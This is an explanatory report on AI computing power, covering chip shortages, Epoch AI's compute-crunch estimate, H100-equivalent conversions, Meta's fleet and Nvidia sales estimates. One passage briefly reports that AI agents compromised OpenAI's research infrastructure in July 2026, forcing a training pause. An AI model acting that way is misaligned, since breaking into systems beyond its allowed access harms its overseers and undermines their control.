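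OpenAI told Information Age that demand for computing power was growing and that it wanted to focus. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products based on its next model. But Sora was also controversial, costly to run and popular only briefly. OpenAI might have closed it even if it could have rented any number of chips at a high price, because coding earns more per chip. The closure shows that computing power was valuable, but not that OpenAI couldn't buy more.

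Usage limits are a clearer sign of a shortage, at least when they apply to paying customers, because the company is refusing demand at a price it set itself. In 2026, Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times.

### From missing chips to slower progress

These cases concern particular products and moments. The broader argument that the shortage held back AI has four premises: progress depends on computing power, developers would have used more of it, they couldn't get it, and nothing else would have stopped them.

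The link between progress and computing power has the most formal support in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on the training computation C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use computation E:

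dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast. Chips therefore contribute to progress twice, through training and through experiments. If both uses grow together, the result is:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research and training computation

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with computation, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They found γ to be about 0.45, which means that ten times the training computation makes the time horizon almost three times as long.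 An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, so training and experiments contribute about equally.

These figures suggest, very roughly, that if a developer had always had twice as much computing power, its models' time horizons would be about 1.85 times as long. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the developer would have been about six months ahead. That is a substantial lead, but it's small compared with what people sometimes mean when they say a chip shortage is holding AI back.

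The six-month estimate may also be too high. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only computing power limits research, not the number or skill of the researchers. Adding human labour to their model changes the forecasts little. With labour included, halving the growth of computing power would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But their assumption also rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms very quickly without many more chips.

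One forecast concerns a future slowdown in spending, not the past shortage. OpenAI's projections, as reported in 2025, had its computing power growing more slowly from about 2028. Under that scenario, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implies. Progress in 2026 has been faster than that trend, so these estimates are out of date. Computing power clearly matters, but progress also seems to have sped up more than the growth in chips would explain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and expected similar growth in 2026.

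The premise that developers would have used more chips is the easiest to defend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The median had risen to $2,400 by the time of a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Emberson found a similarly steep trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

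OpenAI's researchers don't pay these prices, and running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges, so the figures don't show how much the company would pay for more chips. But when a chip serves a researcher, OpenAI gives up the chance to use it for a customer.

A more direct test came in August 2026, when OpenAI moved work on its newest model, Astra, to more secure systems because it had evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. Researchers evidently had other work waiting, though it was probably less valuable, since they hadn't chosen to do it first.

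### Whether the leading developers could have bought more chips

It's less clear that the leading developers couldn't get more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use, and the three companies had fewer than 4 million of them. Adding the frontier AI teams at Google and Meta brings the share to somewhat under half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for adverts and videos, and other work.

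The leading developers could therefore expand their computing faster than the world's supply grew by outbidding other users. In 2026 Anthropic rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. For a company that can afford this, the problem seems to be high prices more than a lack of supply.

However, much of the remaining capacity is committed under long contracts, and in 2023 even a developer with plenty of money could wait six months for chips. Outbidding others also moves chips between developers without adding to the supply. The chips Anthropic gained were no longer available to xAI, so the change sped up AI as a whole only if Anthropic used them better.

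Companies can also take a larger share of the world's computing power for only so long. Suppose two companies together have 20% of it, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

### Money, power and safety as limits

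The weakest premise is that nothing else would have stopped developers from using more chips. The most obvious other limit is money. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI notes this investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. If the leading developers could no longer outbid others, total investment would have to more than double every year to keep up fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

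But a limit on money and a limit on chips are hard to tell apart. Nvidia sold the H100 for about nine times what it reportedly cost to make. If factories had made many more, the price would probably have fallen, and the same budgets would have bought more chips. A developer that runs out of money while chips are expensive may therefore still be held back by the shortage.

Electricity has limited some sites, but as mentioned earlier, cloud companies told TSMC in early 2026 that chips were the tighter constraint.

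Safety measures can also interrupt AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of the system it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, a pause that more chips wouldn't have shortened. In its September report, OpenAI called computing power "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. This suggests that people, software and safety work were still limiting its research too.

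### Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce in the future with the number people might want. It presents this estimate as opinionated and uncertain.

The estimate assumes that every user gets answers from Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that takes up 500 gigabytes. It also assumes that the model runs on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which combine Blackwell GPUs with CPUs. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these GPUs, installed in racks of 72, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. A typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For coding agents, which read long files, the estimate is repeated with inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens.

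A rack of GB200s takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token to load the weights, or 868 milliseconds for a whole answer, however many users share the rack. Each additional user adds about half a millisecond to load the record of their conversation and about a millisecond of arithmetic to process the input. Good software does the loading and arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Adding users raises output until there are about 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, that happens at only about 130 users.

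The theoretical output is over 600,000 tokens a second per rack, assuming the use of a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. In 111 real tests published by SemiAnalysis, the chips fell well short of their peak speeds, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 400,000. The 3.4 million chips would fill about 47,000 racks, which at this speed would produce about 19 billion tokens a second.

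For demand, the authors have only rough indicators. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. Another estimate puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion. The authors also ask what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple. The table converts everything into output tokens, using the 8,000-to-1,000 ratio for Google and for all providers:

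| | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Capacity with short inputs (8,000 tokens) | 20 billion |
| Capacity with very long inputs (128,000 tokens) | 500 million |
| Google's current use | 130 million |
| All providers' current use | about 570 million |
| Heavy use by all engineers who use AI daily | 200 million to 4 billion |

Capacity is plentiful if most requests are short, but demand may already exceed it if most are as long as those of the heaviest coding agents. The forecast of a crunch is based mainly on growth rates. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more and better chips, while the number of tokens processed grows about tenfold. At those rates, even the 35-fold gap between short-input capacity and current use would close in a little over three years.

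The tenfold growth is the weakest part of the argument. It covers tokens from models of all sizes, and a small model's token may need only a fraction of the computing power that a large model's does. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for computing power is growing much more slowly than tenfold. Prices also fell over the period. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, cost four to six times less than GPT-4 at launch. Some of the growth therefore came from lower prices, and growth would slow if a shortage raised prices again.

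The figures for engineers come from unusually heavy users, and Apple's is a limit on what some engineers can spend, not their actual spending. The capacity figures have errors in both directions. They leave out 60% of the world's AI computing power but count the other 40% as if it only answered requests, when developers also need chips for training and research. The calculation also counts each request as new, although a provider can save much of the work when an agent returns to the same files.

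The authors expect a crunch to raise the price of tokens from large models. Those models would then go to the most productive uses, such as coding, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. AI would become expensive, but not necessarily short in the sense used above. Smaller models are improving quickly enough that everyday users might keep all the capability they have now.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

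Some people argue that a shortage of chips does less harm than it seems to, or even helps, because it forces developers to find methods that need less computing power. In 2023, this seemed to be true of some developers but not all. Open-source developers, who had few GPUs, widely used low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights. According to The Decoder, OpenAI hadn't adopted it yet, even though a lack of GPUs was restricting its fine-tuning service.

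The disputed case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export controls. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to work around the slow connections, which they would have had much less reason to do with H100s. The model was competitive with leading American ones, and many people concluded that the restrictions had made DeepSeek more inventive.

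But algorithms have been improving quickly everywhere, including at companies with far more chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year, though the uncertainty is large. A model released a year or more after its rivals should therefore have been much cheaper to train, whether or not its developer was short of chips. The best-known cost figure for DeepSeek's V3 also covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

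The model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that scarcity should slow the search for efficient methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Scarcity probably gives researchers a stronger reason to save computing power but fewer chances to find out how. Even when a shortage leads to a better method, competitors with more chips can use it once it becomes public, as DeepSeek's did.

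## The H100-equivalent and Meta's fleet of 600,000

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted a video about the company's AI plans. He said Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and "almost 600k H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs".

The 600,000 was a target for December 2024, not a count of chips Meta already had. Zuckerberg didn't list the other GPUs or explain how Meta had converted them into H100s. Anyone checking the figure has to choose a conversion method and look for evidence of what Meta bought.

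### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

The usual conversion compares peak speeds in dense 8-bit operations:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100

The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An A100 reaches 624 trillion, so it counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.315 H100-equivalents (H100e).

Converting the GB200 to H100e takes an extra step, because Nvidia usually advertises its speed per rack and in 4-bit operations. Epoch AI lists a rack of 72 GPUs at 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 10,000 trillion per GPU. Each GPU runs 8-bit operations half as fast, at 5,000 trillion a second, which makes it about 2.5 H100e. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that holds two of these GPUs and a CPU, which is about 5 H100e.

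Amazon's Trainium2 performs about 1,300 trillion operations a second and counts as 0.66 H100e. A fleet with 10,000 each of the A100, GB200 and Trainium2 has 30,000 chips but amounts to about 35,000 H100e, almost three-quarters of which comes from the GB200s.

The table applies the formula to other chips. The last column compares memory speeds, which the unit ignores.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory speed (H100 = 1) |
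|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| Google TPU Ironwood | 2.33 | 2.21 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.84 | 5.73 |

### What Meta's other GPUs could have been

By this conversion, 600,000 H100e can provide about 1,187 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations a second). The 350,000 H100s provide 693 exaFLOP/s, and the other GPUs have to provide the remaining 495.

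If the other GPUs were all A100s, Meta would have needed about 793,000 of them to reach 250,000 H100e. That is hard to believe, since Meta's best-known A100 cluster, the Research SuperCluster, had 16,000, equivalent to only 5,000 H100e. With newer chips, far fewer units could provide the same total: 250,000 H200s, 189,000 of AMD's MI300X or 99,000 GB200s.

The Next Platform, a trade publication about large computer systems, guessed at a breakdown of the fleet in 2024 and called it a thought experiment. It assumed 62,000 V100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2017), 76,000 A100s and 500,000 H100s. By its conversion, the V100s were worth 3,875 H100e and the A100s 23,700, for a total of about 528,000 with the H100s. It also thought Meta could afford 24,000 Blackwell GPUs that year. At 2.27 H100e each, they would bring the total to 582,000, which fits "almost 600,000".

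The breakdown of the 600,000 depends on what the 350,000 refers to. The Next Platform took it as the number of H100s Meta would buy in 2024, and added 150,000 that the market research firm Omdia thought Meta had been due to receive in 2023. A reader commented under the article that 350,000 seemed to be the total at the end of 2024. Zuckerberg's wording, "350k H100s by the end of this year", supports the reader's interpretation. In that case, H100s make up much less of the 600,000, and Meta must have been counting on a lot of other hardware.

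### What Meta seems to have bought

Omdia later estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, including H100s and H200s. If Meta had planned to buy 350,000 that year, it fell short by more than a third. But if 350,000 was the planned total, Omdia's estimates imply that Meta reached it, since adding the 150,000 from 2023 brings the total to 374,000.

Epoch AI interprets the plan to mean that Meta would buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, about 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million that Nvidia sold. Omdia's figure of 224,000 would be 8%. Epoch AI estimates, drawing on financial analysts as well as Omdia, that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If Meta's share of Hoppers was the same, it bought around 300,000 that year and had around 450,000 by the end of it.

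These estimates are rough, but both put Meta above 350,000 Hoppers and below The Next Platform's 500,000. They leave 150,000 to 226,000 H100e for other chips. The Next Platform's guesses for the V100s and A100s cover only about 28,000 of that. AMD is the most likely source of much of the rest, since Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's AI chip sales in 2024 to Meta and Microsoft. Filling the gap would have taken between 90,000 and 150,000 MI300Xs. Blackwell GPUs could have filled part of it too, though Epoch AI suggests that Meta may have ended up with fewer Blackwells and more Hoppers than it had planned.

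Epoch AI also points out that Meta did not confirm whether it had met the goal. A talk at the SC24 supercomputing conference in November 2024 may be an exception. According to Glenn Lockwood's public notes on supercomputing, a speaker named Balaji said that Meta had 350,000 H100s and 600,000 H100e overall. This is weak confirmation, because Zuckerberg had given the same round numbers in January and the year had more than a month left. Balaji may have been repeating the plan rather than reporting a count.

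Even if Meta did reach 600,000, it was using only some of them to develop chatbots. In another talk at the same conference, Balaji said that Meta used half of its GPU infrastructure for recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts people see. The chips were also in more than one place. Earlier in 2024 Meta had described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, and was using one of them to train its Llama 3 models. Together the two clusters held 14% of the planned H100s.

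Single data centres have since grown larger than that whole fleet. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100e, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

### How number formats and sparse speeds change the answer

Meta described the combined speed of its two clusters as 200 exaFLOP/s in sparse 8-bit operations, or 100 in dense ones. Lockwood recalculated the dense figure from the exact number of chips, 49,152, and got 97.3. That correction is small, but dividing the sparse figure of 200 exaFLOP/s by the H100's dense speed would give 101,000 H100e, about twice the real number.

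The number format has a similar effect. Depending on the convention, 600,000 H100s can perform:

| Kind of operation | Total speed (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 593 |
| Sparse 16-bit | 1,187 |
| Dense 8-bit | 1,187 |
| Sparse 8-bit | 2,375 |

The H100-equivalent partly avoids this problem because it is a ratio. The A100 and the H100 both double their speed when they switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents in either format. The ratio is also 0.32 if both speeds are sparse. Errors come from using different kinds of speed for the two chips, such as a dense speed for one and a sparse speed for the other.

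The Next Platform's breakdown contains an error of this kind. It counts 16 V100s as one H100. The V100 can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has no sparse mode. That is about an eighth of the H100's dense speed of 989 trillion, but a sixteenth of its sparse speed of almost 2,000 trillion. With dense speeds for both chips, the 62,000 V100s would be worth about 7,800 H100e instead of 3,875. The difference is small in a total of 600,000, but mixing sparse and dense speeds would matter for AMD's MI300X. Dividing its advertised sparse speed by the H100's dense speed makes each chip worth 2.6 H100e instead of 1.3, and 95,000 of them would be enough to account for Meta's 250,000. There is no evidence that Meta calculated this way, but nobody can rule it out because Meta didn't publish its method.

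Comparing chips in different number formats is sometimes reasonable. Blackwell GPUs have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 doesn't, so an H100 running a 4-bit model must calculate in a longer format. If each chip uses its fastest format, a GB200 equals 5.1 H100s and a GB300 equals 7.6, because Nvidia raised the GB300's 4-bit speed by half. In 8-bit operations, both equal about 2.5. A company that runs its models in 4-bit could fairly claim that its GB300s replace three times as many H100s as the standard conversion gives.

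### Why peak speed misleads for inference

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to how much training a fleet can do, because arithmetic speed usually limits training. It can be a very poor guide to inference, and the H200 is the clearest example. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H200 has the same logic die as the H100 and differs only in its memory, so both chips count as one H100e.

With the 30-billion-weight model from the first section loaded, an H100 has 20 gigabytes left for the records of users' conversations. An H200 has 81, so it can serve four times as many users at once. To write one token for each of them, the chip has to read its whole memory, which takes 24 milliseconds on the H100 and 29 on the H200. Each user of the H200 waits slightly longer for a token, but the chip produces about 3.3 times as many tokens per second. This figure is an upper limit, because it assumes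 that both chips fill their memory and that arithmetic never becomes the bottleneck.

The difference grows when a model needs several chips. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch, takes up 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI's figures imply that the record of a conversation with 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes more. The following comparison puts the model on a server with eight H100s and on a rack with 72 GB300s:

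| | Eight H100s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Left after loading the model | 140 GB | 20,200 GB |
| Long conversations that fit | 31 | about 4,500 |
| Conversations per chip | 4 | 63 |
| Time to read the whole memory | 24 ms | 36 ms |
| Most tokens per second per chip | 160 | 1,740 |

By this simple calculation, a GB300 generates about 11 times as many tokens as an H100, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Faster memory explains a small part of the difference, but most of it comes from having room in memory for more conversations. Each H100's share of the model takes up 62 of its 80 gigabytes, while each GB300's share takes up only 7 of its 288.

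A group of 72 H100s could not share a single copy of the model in the same way, even though they would have enough memory for it. The chips have to exchange data many times for every token, and an H100's connections to other servers are much slower than its connections within a server. The number of chips that can usefully share a model therefore depends on the links between them, which peak speed does not measure.

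AI agents typically have long conversations. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an agent works through a task over many requests, and later requests often repeat much of the earlier conversation. The chip can continue from its record of that conversation unless it has run out of room and discarded the record, in which case it must process the same text again. SemiAnalysis has since added real coding-agent traffic to its InferenceX tests, which used to consist of single requests of fixed length.

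Tests with coding agents show even larger differences than the calculation above. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and increases their number until the answers become too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a rack of GB300s could run 57.5 agents per GPU, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 per GPU on a server with H200s. For the same amount of electricity, the difference was about 24-fold, because a GB300 draws more power.

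These figures come from one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, running at specific speeds. NVIDIA reports results for 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent, and advertises an advantage of "up to" 20 times per megawatt. The difference would presumably be much smaller for a smaller model that fits comfortably on a few H200s.

### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI as an alternative to peak speed. The index compares chips by how much inference they can do, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

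An index of this kind must first fix the workload, because a chip has no single inference speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes the three quantities the index distinguishes. Concurrency is the number of requests a chip serves at once, output speed is the number of tokens per second each request receives, and throughput is the total number of tokens per second the chip produces. Raising concurrency usually raises throughput but lowers the output speed of each request.

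When the industry group MLCommons tested Nvidia's Rubin rack in November 2026, the rack's throughput varied widely with the number of simultaneous requests. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user received only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either result. A fair comparison of two chips therefore requires the same model, the same kind of requests and the same minimum speed per user.

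The next step is to estimate what each chip can do with that workload. Epoch AI's compute crunch estimate from May 2026, which came before the index, is an example of such a calculation. It takes the longer of the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data, then corrects for the gap between specifications and real tests. In the best fit to those tests, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. At peak memory speed, a GB200 rack can read Kimi K2.6's weights in 0.87 milliseconds. At 30% of that speed, it takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the delay brings the total to almost 8. A single user would therefore get at most about 127 tokens a second from the whole rack, instead of the 1,150 calculated from its specifications.

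The May estimate had no separate term for the time chips spend exchanging data, which is one reason its memory efficiency was so low. Omitting this term matters little when every system is the same kind of rack. It would seriously weaken an index that compares racks of 72 GPUs with servers of eight, so the index accounts for the links between chips explicitly.

Finally, the index expresses each chip's result as a share of a GB300's. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the index's agentic workloads, so one H100 counts as 0.04 GB300-equivalents. A million H100s have the same peak 8-bit speed as 400,000 GB300s, but for agentic inference they count as only 40,000.

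The index also gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight. The two use the same silicon, so the standard conversion counts them as almost identical. Some of the difference comes from memory. With Kimi K2.6 loaded, each GPU in the rack has about 280 gigabytes left for conversations, compared with 205 in the server. The rack's faster links presumably explain much of the rest.

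The 25-fold figure is a modelled result for particular workloads, so it is less certain than a published peak speed. The 41-fold difference that Artificial Analysis measured suggests it is at least the right order of magnitude, although the two can't be compared directly because the test used an H200 instead of an H100. Other parts of a system can also change how much a GPU produces. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s for eight hours at a time. When they added shared storage for the records of earlier conversations, the same GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result, but the mechanism is the one described above. Without the storage, 60% of the prompt-processing work was spent on text the system had already seen.

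Memory speed alone would not be a good substitute for the index. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq, whose chips keep their data in memory on the computing die. They have no HBM, so they would score zero in a count of HBM speed, yet they can move 150 trillion bytes a second, compared with 8 trillion for a B200.

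### Growth in inference capacity

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales data and estimated that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit speed rose 2.6-fold. The average unit of peak speed therefore became almost 1.8 times as useful for agents. This seems to be mainly because companies were adding racks of Blackwell GPUs to a stock that still contained many older chips.

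Agentic capacity may not keep growing faster than peak speed. If the world had started the year with only a million H100s and added 640,000 GB300s, total 8-bit speed would have grown 2.6-fold, as it did, but agentic capacity would have grown 17-fold. The actual increase in agentic capacity was much smaller because GB200s and GB300s already made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. As older chips become a smaller part of the total, replacing them adds less, and inference capacity will grow much faster than peak speed only if new designs bring another large improvement in memory or links.

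The result also changes the compute crunch calculation. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year, instead of the 3.4-fold Epoch AI expected in May, companies would have more time before demand overtakes it. But that is still less than half the growth in the number of tokens people use.

The number of GB300s needed to match Meta's fleet varies tenfold with the measure used. In peak 8-bit speed, 600,000 H100s match about 240,000 GB300s. In agentic inference, they match only 24,000, which would fit in 333 racks. The 240,000 figure is a better guide to what Meta could train in 2024, while the 24,000 figure is a better guide to how many coding agents it could run on the same chips today.

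## Estimating how many AI chips have been sold

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, though Meta announced a total for its own fleet. Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue but not how many GPUs it ships. AMD combines its AI chips and server CPUs in one revenue figure. Google has used most of its TPUs itself, so its spending on them appears only within the revenue of its supplier Broadcom. Amazon has given one rounded total for its main chip, and analysts disagree about Huawei's output.

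Epoch AI keeps a database of estimated chip sales. Its methods vary by chip designer, depending on what each company discloses. The estimate for Nvidia matters most, because Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the computing power sold.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The number of GPUs of each model follows from a simple formula:

GPUs shipped = compute revenue × hardware's share × that model's share ÷ average price

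Nvidia divides its data centre revenue into compute, which is mostly GPUs, and networking equipment such as cables and switches. In the year to January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among GPU models using what Nvidia tells investors about each generation.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its first Blackwell GPUs. At $37,000 each, it sold about 297,000 GPUs. The price is uncertain, and the count would be 333,000 at $33,000 or 262,000 at $42,000. Nvidia's quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each one. About 70% of this quarter fell in 2024, which puts roughly 208,000 of the sales in that year. A January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data lists 201,000 for the last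 three months of 2024, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

The intervals come from random sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Combining the most extreme value of every input would make the interval too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. Sampling doesn't correct errors in the input ranges themselves.

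### What buyers pay for a chip

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its current AI chips, so Epoch AI collects them from news reports, analysts and remarks by executives. The sources often disagree. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts estimated the H100's price at $25,000 to $40,000. In September the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut.

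Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up GPUs and servers. An H100 server costs about $35,000 per GPU, including CPUs, memory and other parts. Most of these servers come from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy the GPUs from Nvidia, but Nvidia also sells some complete servers. Those sales raise its compute revenue per GPU somewhat, so Epoch AI widens its price ranges.

The table shows the ranges in Epoch AI's model. The last column divides the middle price by the chip's speed in H100-equivalents.

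| Chip | Price range | Middle price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,000 | $82,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,000 | $15,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
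| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | $12,500 | $9,500 |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU Ironwood | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |

The H20, which Nvidia made for China, cost less than half as much as an H100 but had only about 15% of its peak speed. Chinese buyers therefore paid nearly three times as much for the same peak speed. Google's and Amazon's chips look very cheap partly because their prices include no profit for the designer.

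The Blackwell prices are lower than the cost per GPU of a whole rack, which includes networking equipment. Estimates for a rack of 72 GB200s run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Apple, which buys far fewer AI chips than a hyperscaler, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each rack of GB300s.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs up to October, not counting sales to China. That is an average of $25,000 per GPU.

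Epoch AI added up the Hopper share of Nvidia's compute revenue and got about $126 billion. At $30,000 each, that would be 4.2 million GPUs, which fits Huang's figure of 4 million. A price of $25,000 would give 5 million, which is too high. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the true number was between 3.5 and 4.5 million, which implies an average price of $28,000 to $36,000.

Huang may have rounded $126 billion down to $100 billion. He may also have left out revenue from servers and server parts, though Epoch AI thinks his total should include it. Another possible cause is the L40, a cheaper data centre GPU from the same period. Epoch AI treats L40 sales as zero, so it counts L40 revenue as Hopper revenue. One analyst expected the L40 to bring in $2 to 3 billion in 2023, so it probably explains only a small part of the $26 billion gap. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue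 to A100s, Blackwells or software, although Nvidia was fairly specific about how sales divided between generations.

The finished model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, close to Huang's 4 million, but it is not an independent check on his figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a code error that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. With the intended prices, the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost the same as before the fix.

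The comparison for Blackwell is more informative because the figures still disagree. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, but according to the small print, Nvidia counted each chip as two GPUs, one for each computing die. By the usual definition, Nvidia had shipped 3 million. Anyone who missed this and multiplied 6 million by 2.5 H100e would get 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million, an overcount as large as all the Hoppers and TPUs sold by then.

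Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia sold 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer than Nvidia disclosed. The model may assign some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers, the older generation, since it has 300,000 too many of them. Those extra Hoppers are worth about $8.4 billion, which would buy some 215,000 Blackwells, a little under half of the number missing. Lower prices than the model assumes could explain the rest. It uses the prices of GB200s and GB300s, but Nvidia also sold cheaper versions without the accompanying CPU. If price were the only cause, the average Blackwell would have cost about $33,000 instead of $39,000.

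An error of 15% is small for an estimate made from outside the company. It also suggests that the model's intervals for single quarters, which often extend less than 20% either side of the estimate, are not too wide.

### Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD

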